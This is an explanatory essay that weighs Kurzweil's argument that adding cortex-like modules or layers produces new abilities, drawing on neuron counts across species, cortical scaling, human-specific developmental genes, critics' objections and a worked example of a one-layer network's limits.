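# Can enlarging a cortex-like hierarchy produce new kinds of ability? Brain expansion in evolution and the scaling of artificial networks

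## What is the claim that a larger cortex-like hierarchy would gain new abilities?

The cerebral cortex, or neocortex, is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. It takes part in perception, planning and language, and it is unusually large in humans. Its tissue looks broadly similar across regions, and some researchers have concluded that it consists of one small circuit, repeated many times and arranged in levels. If they are right, a human cortex may differ from a smaller one mostly in how many copies of the circuit it has. Yet humans talk, write and do science, and other mammals do not. The claim is therefore that adding more of the same parts to a brain, or to a machine of similar design, can produce abilities that the smaller system lacks altogether.

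These parts are neurons, cells that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. Two neurons connect at a synapse, and the stronger the synapse, the more the first neuron's signal affects the second. Anatomists divide the cortex into cortical areas, each with its own cell structure, connections and function. Within an area, a cortical column is a small vertical group of neurons that runs through the thickness of the cortical sheet. The column is the usual candidate for the repeated unit.

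An artificial neural network borrows this scheme loosely. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist who has pressed the claim about added cortex hardest, describes a simple version in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Each unit multiplies every input by a number, the weight of that connection, and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the unit fires:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ, and 0 otherwise

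Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and θ is the threshold. The weights and thresholds are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, the network runs on sample problems, and after each one an algorithm shifts the parameters towards values that would have given a better answer. This continues until accuracy stops improving. The units are arranged in layers, and in the simplest case each layer takes its input from the layer below. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. A network can be enlarged by increasing either, but the effects differ.

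### A hierarchy of patterns

Such a hierarchy might recognise a written word in stages. Units at the lowest level respond to single strokes, such as a vertical, a horizontal or a curve. Their outputs feed units for letters, so that a vertical with three horizontals to its right activates the unit for E. Letter units feed word units in the same way.

Signals also run downwards. Suppose a stain covers most of the third letter of BR?AD. The units for BREAD and BROAD both become partly active, and their signals to the level below make the units for E and O easier to trigger, but not those for K or T. One horizontal stroke visible at the edge of the stain is then enough to trigger the unit for E. In a sympathetic column on Kurzweil, the science writer Matt Ridley describes information flowing both up to more abstract levels and back down.

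The same scheme applies beyond letters. *How to Create a Mind* (Kurzweil, 2012) defines hierarchical thinking in general terms. A mammal understands a structure made of several elements, represents the whole arrangement with a symbol, and uses that symbol as one element in a larger arrangement. For example, words become elements of sentences, and sentences become elements of stories. On this view, adding units lets the hierarchy represent more patterns, and adding levels lets it represent more abstract ones.

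The idea draws on older work by Vernon Mountcastle, an American neurophysiologist who found columns in the cat's cortex in the 1950s. In 1978 he argued that the areas of the cortex probably all carry out the same basic operation, and that visual and auditory areas differ mainly in their connections. Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot hand-held computer, built a general theory on that proposal in *On Intelligence* (2004). In his account, the cortex stores sequences of patterns in a hierarchy and predicts what comes next by retrieving a whole sequence from a fragment of it. Kurzweil adopted much of this. But the claim that all areas carry out the same operation doesn't establish what happens when there is more cortex.

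### Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil became known for machines that read print aloud and turn speech into text, and his theory treats the cortex as a pattern recogniser too. *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (Brian O'Keefe, 2013), an interview for the magazine Fortune, contains the most compact version of the argument, which has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The cortex is one module of roughly 100 neurons, repeated about 300 million times. All the modules recognise patterns by the same algorithm, and they form a hierarchy.
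2. When evolution last added cortex, with the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, humans gained language, art, science, music and literature. The additional quantity made this leap possible.
3. A further addition would act as the last one did.

Conclusion: a person or machine with many more modules would make another leap of the same order.

The third premise is a reconstruction, since Kurzweil does not state it but asks his interviewer to imagine what the next expansion "will permit qualitatively". The conclusion does not follow without this premise.

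The first premise implies that the human cortex has 30 billion neurons, in 300 million modules of 100 neurons each, but counts come out at about 16 billion. That is enough for about 160 million modules of 100 neurons, or 300 million modules of about 53. An error of a factor of two does little to weaken the argument, which depends on how much cortex evolution added and not on the total. But the figure of 300 million rests on an assumed module size, and nobody has counted 300 million separate recognisers in a piece of tissue.

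The second premise has a more serious weakness. Kurzweil told O'Keefe that the extra cortex was "the enabling factor", which makes it a necessary condition for language and science, but the conclusion requires extra cortex to be enough, or nearly enough, to produce a leap. *How to Create a Mind* names "one other enabling factor", the thumb, and holds that human knowledge could grow without limit only because people had tools. If the leap required a large cortex, hands and a long accumulation of tools, then adding more cortex might do rather little. The same book says that the human cortex reached a "threshold of sophistication and capacity", but this does not show how much capacity contributed.

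In 2024 Kurzweil put the growth of the brain at roughly one cubic inch every 100,000 years. Growth that gradual produces a leap only if ability barely changes below some size and increases greatly above it. Kurzweil asserts that such a threshold exists but doesn't say where it is. As support, he notes that chimpanzees learn a limited set of signs, but their sentences stay at simple noun-verb sequences and never expand indefinitely as human ones do. The contrast is real, but the two species differ in much besides the size of their cortex.

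Kurzweil spoke to O'Keefe of calling up a billion or 10 billion recognisers for a few seconds, which is about 3 or 33 times the number he estimates the brain has. In *How to Make a Mind*, an article drawn from the 2012 book, Kurzweil (2013) goes on to trillions, and a single trillion would be more than 3,000 times that number. He thinks biology cannot expand this way because the skull has no room for frontal lobes even 10 percent larger. Kurzweil is therefore extrapolating across several orders of magnitude from the one case in which more cortex is supposed to have brought a leap.

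O'Keefe asked Kurzweil whether more processing power would change how people think or only give them more memory and access to more information. Kurzweil answered that adults have filled up their cortexes and must keep forgetting in order to learn. This is a claim about storage. More storage could let someone know more languages, but that is different from being able to do something no one could do before, and Kurzweil moves from greater storage to new abilities without an argument.

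His own plan for a digital cortex also includes much besides extra modules. In *How to Make a Mind* he says that a hierarchical system learns only one or two levels at a time, so a bigger one would still need a long education, starting from networks that have already learned to recognize speech and print. He would add a critical-thinking module, which he says the human brain lacks, to search stored ideas for contradictions. He would also let the system step through more lists at once than the four he thinks people can manage, and connect it to exact databases. Such a machine might well do something new, but with so many other changes it would be hard to attribute that to its size.

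### The restatement of 2024 and the cloud-connected cortex

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the conclusion but shifts the emphasis from the number of recognisers, which Kurzweil stressed in 2012, to the depth of the hierarchy. He now writes that computers will let people "add many more layers to our neocortices" and that this will unlock "entirely new modes of thought". This version is arguably better, because a new top level would combine whatever the present top level produces, whereas extra units at the level where strokes become letters might let a reader learn more alphabets. In 2012 he also preferred hidden Markov models, a statistical method from speech recognition, and had a low opinion of neural networks, but by 2024 he credits deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, with re-creating the powers of the cortex.

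The forecast attached to the argument has not changed. In 2013 he expected that in the 2030s devices the size of blood cells would travel through the bloodstream to the brain and connect it wirelessly to the cloud. In the 2024 book he again predicts that the upper levels of the cortex will be connected in the 2030s. He expects the non-biological part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part at that stage, and the whole mind to be extended many millions of times by 2045.

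Brain implants in 2026 are far from adding a level to anyone's cortex. The devices implanted so far require a medical procedure and restore lost functions, such as speech or control of a cursor. They have at most some thousands of electrodes, while the cortex has 16 billion neurons. Sam Kean, who reviewed the 2024 book for The American Scholar in *We Are the Borg*, observed that the book's blood-borne devices have yet to be invented.

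Kean's second doubt bears directly on the third premise. Kurzweil concedes that programs such as Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, process information in ways alien to human thought. Kean asked why a brain joined to such a program should produce anything except a jumble. The argument from repetition is about adding more of the same parts, so it does not cover a different kind of part connected wirelessly.

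### The critics

Three reviewers of Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind* raised objections that are still unresolved. In The Washington Post, the computer scientist Simson Garfinkel (2013) wrote that the brain probably has many more algorithms than the one Kurzweil describes. He also objected to calling the proposal a theory, because nobody can test it.

The second half of this seems too strong. Physiologists can look for cortical areas that work by different algorithms, and finding two would show that the first premise is false. The charge fits the second premise better, since Kurzweil doesn't say how to measure a leap, so we can't tell whether a given addition of cortex should have produced one. Garfinkel also mocked the practical programme as "build something that can learn, then give it stuff to learn", which is a fair description of how engineers later made large neural networks.

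Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, wrote in The New Yorker in 2012 that little in the theory was new except its name. It resembled the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and was even closer to Hawkins's software. Marcus wanted a working computer model as proof, and pointed out that programmers had already built many machines on similar principles, often with poor results. He saw the mind as a "kluge", an improvised patchwork left by evolution, rather than one elegant mechanism. He discussed this view in his interview with Nikola Danaylov (2012), in *Gary Marcus on AI*.

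The complaint about poor performance is now out of date. Kurzweil can point to GPT-4 and Gemini, large language models that turn instructions in ordinary language into computer code, which no system of 2012 could do. The complaint about proof still stands, because these models do not implement Kurzweil's hierarchy of 100-neuron modules, and their success supports his theory of the cortex only indirectly. *Gary Marcus on AI*, a later note on the interview that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted under the same title, credits Marcus with having said in 2012 that scale alone would not be enough, and says the field has caught up with him. That assessment is generous, because much of the progress in between came from larger networks with more training data. Measurement is needed to determine whether scale alone was responsible.

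The philosopher Colin McGinn objected to Kurzweil's use of the word "pattern". In his review, which the magazine Berfrois excerpted as *Mind Out*, he argued that recognising patterns belongs to perception, and that imagination, reasoning, intention, calculation and mood are something else. If so, adding pattern recognisers to a cortex might sharpen sight and hearing without improving reasoning, and the first premise would not connect with the second.

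Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* offers an answer of sorts, since it treats memory and reasoning as the activation of the same stored patterns that serve perception. This is an unfinished hypothesis. It is fairly clear how a word unit could help fill in a missing letter, but much less clear how units of that type would weigh two plans. The book also replies to those who say that a program like Watson merely does statistics. It argues that the cortex uses mathematically similar methods, so by this standard humans understand nothing either. That argument works only for someone who already accepts the account of the cortex that McGinn rejects.

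McGinn also complained that Kurzweil writes about neurons as though they were little people who see and shout. Joe Herbert, a Cambridge neuroscientist, disputed this in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 2013. He wasn't defending the book, and called McGinn's review devastating, but he insisted that assemblies of neurons do recognise and understand, and that the brain generates the mind as wings enable flight. McGinn replied that wings enable a bird to fly, but it is the bird that flies. The capacity argument doesn't depend on who is right, because one can restate it in terms of what people can do when they have more cortex. Herbert's stronger objection to it is that computers and brains may both recognise patterns but do so differently, which weakens any inference from one to the other.

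### Three senses of "qualitatively new"

Kurzweil speaks of a qualitative leap without saying what would count as one. The phrase can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

In the weakest sense, an ability is qualitatively new if a large system scores above chance on a test where smaller systems of the same design do not. For example, guessing earns 25 percent on a test with four options per question. If every small system scores about 25 percent and a large one scores 60 percent, the large one has a new ability in this sense. This sense is the easiest to measure, but it depends on the test, because a different way of marking could reveal partial progress in the smaller systems.

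In a stricter sense, a larger system gains a new ability when it can solve a problem that no setting of the smaller system's parameters solves. Kurzweil gives the example of one-layer networks, which were mathematically incapable of solving some kinds of problems. The standard example of such a problem has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and requires an output of 1 only when exactly one input is 1. A single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ fires on either input alone only if w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, and it stays silent when both inputs are 0 only if θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1. Adding more units to the same layer does not help, because each faces the same constraint, but adding a second layer does. In this case the new ability comes from greater depth and not from greater width, which is a point in favour of the 2024 version of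 Kurzweil's claim over the earlier one.

In the third sense, which concerns learning, a behaviour is new if no smaller system learns it however long it trains, even if suitable parameter settings exist. Experiments can make this plausible but cannot fully establish it, since every training run ends. They can refute it if a small system that seemed incapable learns the behaviour after a longer run, which shows that the larger system only learned it faster.

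If a system formally cannot solve a problem, it cannot learn to solve it either, but it may still score above chance. In the two-input problem, random guessing gets two of the four cases right on average, and a single unit can get three right but never all four. An above-chance score in a small system therefore does not show that a larger system has merely improved an ability the small one already had.

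Kurzweil's remark that chimpanzees are "not capable" of indefinitely complex sentences seems to use the second sense. His evidence comes from animals that people taught to sign, and it could at best support a claim in the third sense.

The three premises need different kinds of evidence. Evidence on the first comes from anatomy and physiology, which can show whether the number, types and wiring of neurons in a column stay constant across areas and species, and whether tissue from one area can do another's job. Even perfectly uniform wiring would not fully establish the premise, because one circuit can perform different operations on different inputs.

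The evidence on the second premise comes from comparing species and from evolutionary history. We would want to know whether problem-solving across species rises with the number of cortical neurons, whether any animal with a cortex as large as the human one lacks everything on Kurzweil's list, and whether language and art appeared when the cortex grew or long afterwards. If a change in wiring or learning accompanied the growth and explained the new abilities better, that would be strong evidence against the premise.

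Only the third premise can be tested directly, and the tests are done on artificial networks. Engineers can change the size of a network while keeping its design and training data fixed, whereas evolution never changed only the size of a brain. If large networks have abilities that small ones lack in the second or third sense, then quantity can have the effect that Kurzweil attributes to it, at least in networks. Applying that result to a cortex also requires assuming that the cortex shares whatever feature of the networks produced it.

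## What did evolution add when it enlarged the cortex?

Kurzweil's first premise, that the cortex is one module repeated some 300 million times, has reasonable anatomical support. Almost everywhere in a mammal's cortex, neurons are arranged in six layers with a similar division of labour. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* (Lancaster, 2024) describes how neurons in the deep layers send their output fibres, called axons, out of the cortex, while neurons in the upper layers send theirs to other parts of the cortex, sometimes in the opposite hemisphere. The same layout is found in areas for sight and hearing, and in mice as well as humans.

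The best experimental evidence that cortical areas are interchangeable comes from ferrets. In 1988 Mriganka Sur and colleagues reported operations on newborn ferrets that deprived fibres from the eye of their usual targets. The fibres grew instead into the part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, that normally passes on sound. This part still sent signals to the auditory cortex, which therefore developed with visual input. In the grown animals, neurons there responded to light, many preferred edges at a particular angle, and together they formed a rough map of the visual field. In 2000 the same laboratory showed that ferrets rewired in one hemisphere responded to a light as a light rather than a sound, even when only the rewired pathway could process it.

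The tissue's origin still mattered, since the map was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex and the animals saw less sharply with it. The experiment also substituted one primary sensory area for another, so it provides little evidence about whether either could perform the functions of the frontal lobe.

### One circuit or several?

Two areas of cortex can have similar-looking layers but contain different types of neuron, which is evidence against a single circuit. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues sorted neurons from a visual and a motor area of the mouse cortex by the genes active in each cell. The two areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, which damp the activity of their neighbours, but few types of excitatory neuron, which carry signals over longer distances.

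The number of cells varies too. Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*, cut the right cortex of a 65-year-old woman into 101 slices, each 2 millimetres thick, and counted the neurons. The occipital cortex at the back, which handles vision, had one relation between volume and number of neurons, and the rest of the cortex had another. The result comes from one hemisphere of one person, but it fits neither a uniform cortex nor one in which every area has its own relation.

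The differences between species are far greater. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports an average of about 123,000 neurons under each square millimetre of cortical surface in a squirrel monkey, 80,000 in a human and 11,000 in an African elephant. If columns were the same in every species, these numbers would be about equal. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that evolution cannot have enlarged the cortex simply by adding identical columns.

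Some researchers doubt that the column does anything as a unit. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in 2005 that it is a structure without a function. They noted, for example, that some squirrel monkeys have bands of visual cortex that favour one eye or the other, while others lack them, with no known difference in how well they see.

The wiring between areas is also less orderly than Kurzweil's hierarchy of strokes, letters and words. In the macaque, the first visual area sends fibres to the second but also directly to areas several levels higher, and nearly every upward connection has a matching downward one. Claus Hilgetag and colleagues showed in 1996 that a very large number of different orderings fit the known connections equally well, so although the visual system has a bottom and a top, the levels in between have no unique order.

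The evidence still supports a common cortical plan with local modifications. This is weaker than Kurzweil's premise, though it may be most of what he needs. His argument requires that added tissue can take on whatever function its inputs determine, not that every column has 100 neurons. The ferret experiments show something close to that flexibility for the senses.

### Counting neurons

For a long time biologists compared brains by weight, a measure on which humans don't rank first. An elephant examined in a 2014 study had a 4.6-kilogram brain, about three times the human average, and a cortex with twice the mass of ours. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a Brazilian neuroscientist, proposed comparing the number of neurons instead, and she and Roberto Lent devised a quick way to count them.

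The method is the isotropic fractionator. Researchers grind a piece of fixed brain in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain whole, suspended in a known volume of liquid. They stain all the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA, count those in a few small samples, and scale up to the full volume. A second stain marks only the nuclei of neurons, so researchers can count their share of the total. The older approach, stereology, preserves the tissue's structure. Researchers count cells under a microscope in a systematic sample of thin sections and scale up from the fraction of the cortex sampled.

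| Species | Neurons in the cortex | How obtained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | about 14 million | isotropic fractionator | an earlier count by Herculano-Houzel's laboratory |
| Macaque | 1 to 3 billion (range includes baboons) | isotropic fractionator | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Chimpanzee | about 8 billion | estimate, no direct count | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Human | 16.3 billion | isotropic fractionator | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
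| African elephant | 5.6 billion | isotropic fractionator | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Northern minke whale | 3.2 billion | isotropic fractionator | Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2025 |
| Northern minke whale | 12.8 billion | stereology | Eriksen and Pakkenberg, 2007 |
| Long-finned pilot whale | over 37 billion | stereology | Mortensen and colleagues, 2014 |

By the first method, humans have more cortical neurons than any other animal in the table. The elephant has 257 billion neurons in total and we have 86 billion, but 97.5 percent of the elephant's are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

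Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, reported that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has more cortical neurons than any mammal studied before it, including humans. If they are right, the number of neurons cannot be enough for Kurzweil's leap, because the pilot whale has more than twice as many as we do but no writing or science. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, recounted the neurons in another species that had a high stereological count. They divided one half of a single whale's cortex into 148 blocks, counted every block and doubled the result, which came to a quarter of the earlier figure for that species. The same group predicts only about 3 billion neurons for the pilot whale, based on related land mammals such as pigs and antelopes,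 and suspects that the stereologists sampled too little tissue.

I̶t would be premature to treat the matter as closed.

The second stain marks the nuclei of neurons, and if it works badly on tissue stored for years, some neurons will be counted as other cells. Other cells outnumbered neurons by 42 to 1 in this cortex, so ten billion misclassified neurons would have raised the count of other cells by only about 7 percent, too little to notice. However, the same stain identified 54 billion neurons in the same whale's cerebellum, which suggests that it worked. The low figure seems more likely to be right, but it comes from one animal, and the figure for the pilot whale is still a prediction.

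Human counts vary as well. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion cortical neurons, and in each study some people had about twice as many as others. The lowest individual count, 7.2 billion, is below the estimate for the chimpanzee. Part of this variation must come from the methods, so the usual claim that humans have twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes is accurate to within perhaps a factor of one and a half.

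### Why a primate brain holds more neurons

A primate brain holds many more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size. In most mammals, neurons become larger as they become more numerous, so the tissue grows faster than the cell count. As Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues explain, primates largely avoided the resulting decline in neuron density. A rodent cortex scaled up to the size of a monkey's would have fewer, larger neurons than the monkey's. Primates did not evolve unusually small neurons, however. A milligram of grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies, holds up to 122,000 neurons in a mouse, about 21,000 in a human and about 3,700 in an elephant.

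Biologists express such regularities as allometry, the way the size of a part changes with the size of the whole. For entire brains the relation is

M = c × Nᵇ

where M is the mass of the brain, N is its number of neurons, and c and b are constants fitted to the data. The exponent b is about 1.29 for non-primate mammals and 1.13 for primates. With ten times as many neurons, a non-primate brain therefore becomes about 19 times heavier, and a primate brain about 13 times. Applied to a brain of 1.5 kilograms, the non-primate relation gives between 25 and 30 billion neurons. A human brain of about that mass has 86 billion.

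*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* finds that the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate with that many neurons, and that only the number of neurons is remarkable. This supports Kurzweil's view, because it suggests that evolution enlarged an existing design. If the chimpanzee estimate is right, the final step was also small, since the leap to language and science that Kurzweil describes came with only a doubling.

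Neurons use a lot of energy, which may be why large cortices are rare. Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović (2013), in *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, cite a figure of about 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. Eight billion more neurons would therefore need about 48 kilocalories a day, which is little for a person who eats cooked food but a burden for an ape that spends much of the day chewing leaves.

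### Wider or deeper?

Like an artificial network, a cortex can grow in width or in depth. Its surface area gives some indication of its width. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag, 2020) puts this at about 105 square centimetres per hemisphere in the macaque and 973 in the human, a factor of 9.3. The number of mapped areas differs much less, at 129 in the macaque and a little over 180 in the human, a factor of 1.4. The average mapped area is therefore nearly seven times as large in the human, at about 5.4 square centimetres compared with 0.8.

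Different teams made these maps using different criteria, and a finer map of the human cortex might find more areas. But for the average area to have stayed the same size, a human hemisphere would need about 1,200 of them, and no map shows close to that many. Changeux and colleagues point to a theory in which the number of areas rises with the root of the number of neurons, because a brain with too many separate regions would need too much wiring. If this means the square root, the theory predicts about 475 human areas. The count did rise, but even more slowly than the theory predicts.

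A cortex can gain areas without gaining levels, since several areas can work side by side at one level. In 1991, Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen arranged 32 visual areas of the macaque into about ten cortical levels. They worked out the order from the layers in which fibres from one area end in another. Researchers trace these fibres by injecting a marker into a living animal's brain. Nobody can do this in people, and brain scans do not show the layers in enough detail. So we don't know how many levels the human cortex has, or whether it has more than a macaque's.

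The evidence suggests that evolution mostly widened the cortex's areas and perhaps added a few levels. This is a problem for the 2024 version of Kurzweil's claim, because the one precedent he cites may not have added any levels. But a brain can take more processing steps without more levels, because signals in the cortex travel in loops and can pass through the same areas again. Alternatively, depth may be the wrong quantity to look at. Rodriguez and Granger's theory instead ties what a brain can compute to the ratio of cortex to the structures beneath it.

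### Where the growth went

Some parts of the cortex grew much more than others. In *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks*, Wei, de Lange and colleagues (2019) reconstructed the cortical surface from brain scans of 29 chimpanzees and 30 humans and compared the two species region by region. Part of the lower frontal lobe was 4.0 times as large in humans, a region further up the frontal lobe was 3.8 times as large, and the lower parietal lobe on the right was 3.7 times as large. These regions are association cortex, which combines information from other areas. The strips that control movement and register touch were only 1.2 to 1.4 times as large.

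The contrast is weaker when averaged over whole networks. In the three networks that Wei and colleagues class as cognitive, regions expanded only 1.2 times as much as the visual and motor regions combined, partly because some visual cortex also expanded a lot, including the lingual gyrus, at 2.9 times. Surface area is also an imperfect guide to the number of neurons, since Ribeiro and colleagues found that neurons are unevenly spread across the cortex.

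Researchers have argued longest about the prefrontal cortex, the association cortex at the front of the brain, which takes part in planning. Early in the twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann reported that it makes up 29 percent of the cortex in humans, 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus macaques. Allometry alone can produce a rising share. For example, if the prefrontal cortex grows as the power 1.2 of the rest of the cortex, a tenfold increase in the rest makes the prefrontal part almost 16 times larger and raises its share from 10 to 15 percent. Humans are therefore exceptional only if their prefrontal cortex is larger than the trend among other primates predicts.

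By 2013 several brain-scan studies had found that the human frontal lobe as a whole is about as large as the trend across primates predicts. One had found more white matter, the tissue made of long-distance fibres, beneath the human prefrontal cortex than the amount of grey matter there would predict. Ribeiro and colleagues added that, in the one hemisphere they studied, the number of neurons was related to volume in the same way in the prefrontal cortex as in the rest of the cortex outside the occipital region. In 2016 Mariana Gabi and others from the same laboratory reported that the prefrontal region holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. Chad Donahue and colleagues disagreed in 2018, finding that the prefrontal share of grey matter was 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees and up to 1.9 times as large as in macaques.

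Much of the disagreement comes from where each group draws the border of the prefrontal cortex. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory counts all cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. That line is easy to find in any species, but it leaves out prefrontal tissue further back, and may leave out more in humans. Donahue's team used borders based on tissue structure, which follow the anatomy more closely but are harder to place consistently. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory also counted neurons, while Donahue's team measured volume, so both results could be correct.

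For the capacity argument, the absolute number of prefrontal neurons may matter more than their share of the cortex. Even if the share were 8 percent in both species, humans would have about 1.3 billion prefrontal neurons and chimpanzees about 0.6 billion. The dispute does matter for what evolution selected. The prefrontal cortex grew as part of general enlargement if its size lies on the scaling line, but a size above the line would mean that selection also favoured this region in particular, so general enlargement would not fully describe what changed.

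### The tethering hypothesis

Randy Buckner and Fenna Krienen proposed in 2013 that uneven growth changed how the cortex is wired. In the embryo, chemical signals from a few sources help determine where the primary sensory and motor areas form, and input from the senses then shapes these areas further. Buckner and Krienen compare the areas to anchors. In a small cortex, nearly all the tissue lies close to an anchor and develops into a chain in which each area passes its results to the next. As the cortex expanded, the anchors' influence did not reach proportionally further, so large regions between them became "untethered". On this hypothesis, the untethered regions connected with one another over long distances and formed the association networks.

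If this is right, enlarging the cortex changed the network's form without adding any new type of part. It would also count against the idea that expansion mainly added levels to the hierarchy, because the new tissue would lie largely outside it, in parallel networks. The hypothesis fits the map of Wei and colleagues fairly well, since the regions that grew most are mostly far from the primary areas.

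But this account is a reconstruction from adult brains and knowledge of development in other animals. Nobody has enlarged a cortex and observed the proposed change in its tissue. Wei and colleagues also note that scans of chimpanzees and macaques show activity in a version of the default-mode network, a set of association areas active in humans when they remember or imagine. At least one such network therefore seems to be older than the human expansion, which would have enlarged and perhaps rearranged it.

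### How extra cell divisions enlarge the cortex

Neurons do not divide. They come from progenitor cells in the embryo, and the size of the cortex depends largely on how these divide. Stepien, Vaid and Huttner (2021), in *Length of the Neurogenic Period*, distinguish a division that turns one progenitor into two from a division that yields one progenitor and one neuron. The first kind doubles the pool, while the second adds neurons at a steady rate. In the simplest case, a founder cell goes through p rounds of doubling and then q rounds of making neurons, and the number of neurons is

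N = 2ᵖ × q

With three rounds of doubling and seven of making neurons, one founder cell produces 56 neurons. An eighth round of making neurons raises this to 64, but a fourth round of doubling raises it to 112. Even if the total stays at ten rounds, four of doubling and six of making neurons produce 96. Real development is messier, but the arithmetic shows how a slight change in timing can produce a much larger cortex. The human cortex is about one doubling larger than a chimpanzee's and about ten doublings larger than a mouse's.

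A cortex also grows larger when it has more time to produce neurons. Stepien and colleagues put this period at 9 or 10 days in the mouse and about 110 in the human. The neuroscientist Pasko Rakic's long-standing hypothesis is that doublings early in this period add founder cells along the cortical sheet and so widen it. Later divisions mainly add neurons to the upper layers, which form last.

Some of the genes involved exist only in humans. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025), in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, studied two that lie side by side on chromosome 1. They injected the genes' messenger RNA into single progenitors in the cortex of mouse embryos, and put the genes into chimpanzee organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. NOTCH2NLB made the progenitors next to the brain's fluid-filled cavity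 multiply. NBPF14 did not, but it tilted the plane in which they divided, so more daughter cells detached from the cavity's surface. In the mouse tissue, 43 percent of the daughter cells were still attached after a day when NBPF14 was added, compared with 66 percent without it.

The detached cells matter because many become basal radial glia, progenitors that are rare in mice but plentiful in humans and can keep dividing for a long time. NOTCH2NLB alone increased the number of attached progenitors but did not make more of them detach. NBPF14 alone moved cells from the attached pool to the detached one without enlarging the attached pool. Together, the two genes increased the number of detached cells while the attached pool kept renewing itself.

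These experiments lasted days and did not produce an adult brain, so they show that the two genes can shift the balance, but not how much of the human cortex depends on them. In people, *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* links missing copies of the NOTCH2NL genes to unusually small heads and extra copies to unusually large ones, though these deletions and duplications can also affect neighbouring genes. Another human-specific gene, ARHGAP11B, enlarged and folded the cortex of marmoset fetuses, but this does not show what such an animal could do.

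New genes are only part of what changed. Schütze, Kolodziejczyk and colleagues (2026, *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution*) grew organoids from gorilla, chimpanzee and human cells and looked for stretches of DNA that control the activity of genes all three species share. They found 599 candidates that were more accessible in human basal radial glia than in those of either ape, which suggests these stretches are more active in humans. Many of them contact genes that affect cell shape. When the team disrupted two of these genes, FAM107A and CNGA3, in human organoids, fewer basal radial glia had complex shapes.

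Earlier work had linked such shapes to a greater capacity to divide. According to The Brighter Side's *Researchers identify nearly 600 genetic differences in human chimpanzee and gorilla brains*, disrupting FAM107A also reduced the number of neurons, but raising its activity in chimpanzee organoids affected cell shape in much the same way as disrupting it in human ones. A cell apparently needs the right amount of FAM107A activity. The 599 regions are candidates identified from two samples per species, and the team tested only two of the genes directly.

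### What changed besides size

So far, the cortex seems to have grown by small adjustments to an old process, and evidence from adult tissue partly supports this. Lancaster reports that humans have the same cortical layers as other great apes, with the same cell types in similar proportions, and that nobody has yet shown that any type of neuron is uniquely human. She concludes that human evolution increased the number of modules rather than the number of neurons in each. This is compatible with the elephant data, because columns can differ greatly between elephants and primates yet be very similar in two closely related apes.

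The connections did change. Human neurons have longer and more branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals, than chimpanzee neurons in every cortical area that researchers have compared. According to Lancaster, they also have four times as many dendritic spines, the small swellings where most excitatory synapses form. Since humans have twice as many neurons, this would mean eight times as many synapses. She puts the increase at about 14 trillion synapses, which implies only about 1,000 per human neuron. Anatomists usually quote several thousand, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But if the ratio is even roughly right, synapses increased more than neurons did, and counting only modules would miss most of the added capacity.

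SRGAP2, which humans carry in extra copies, is one gene with a known part in this. The best-studied copy, SRGAP2C, increases the number of synapses and makes them mature more slowly. In July 2026, Carlos Diaz-Salazar, Franck Polleux and colleagues reported that the human copies also slow the maturation of microglia, immune cells that help determine which synapses survive. Microglia take about three weeks to mature in a mouse and four to eight years in a human, according to SciTechDaily's summary of the work.

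Human brain development is slow in other ways too. Changeux and colleagues note that the human brain grows about fivefold after birth and continues developing for 15 years or longer, while experience helps to determine which synapses remain. A child's cortex therefore develops amid speech and teaching for far longer than a chimpanzee's takes to mature. Because the added tissue came with a much longer education, comparing the two species cannot separate the effect of education from that of the tissue, which Kurzweil credits for the leap.

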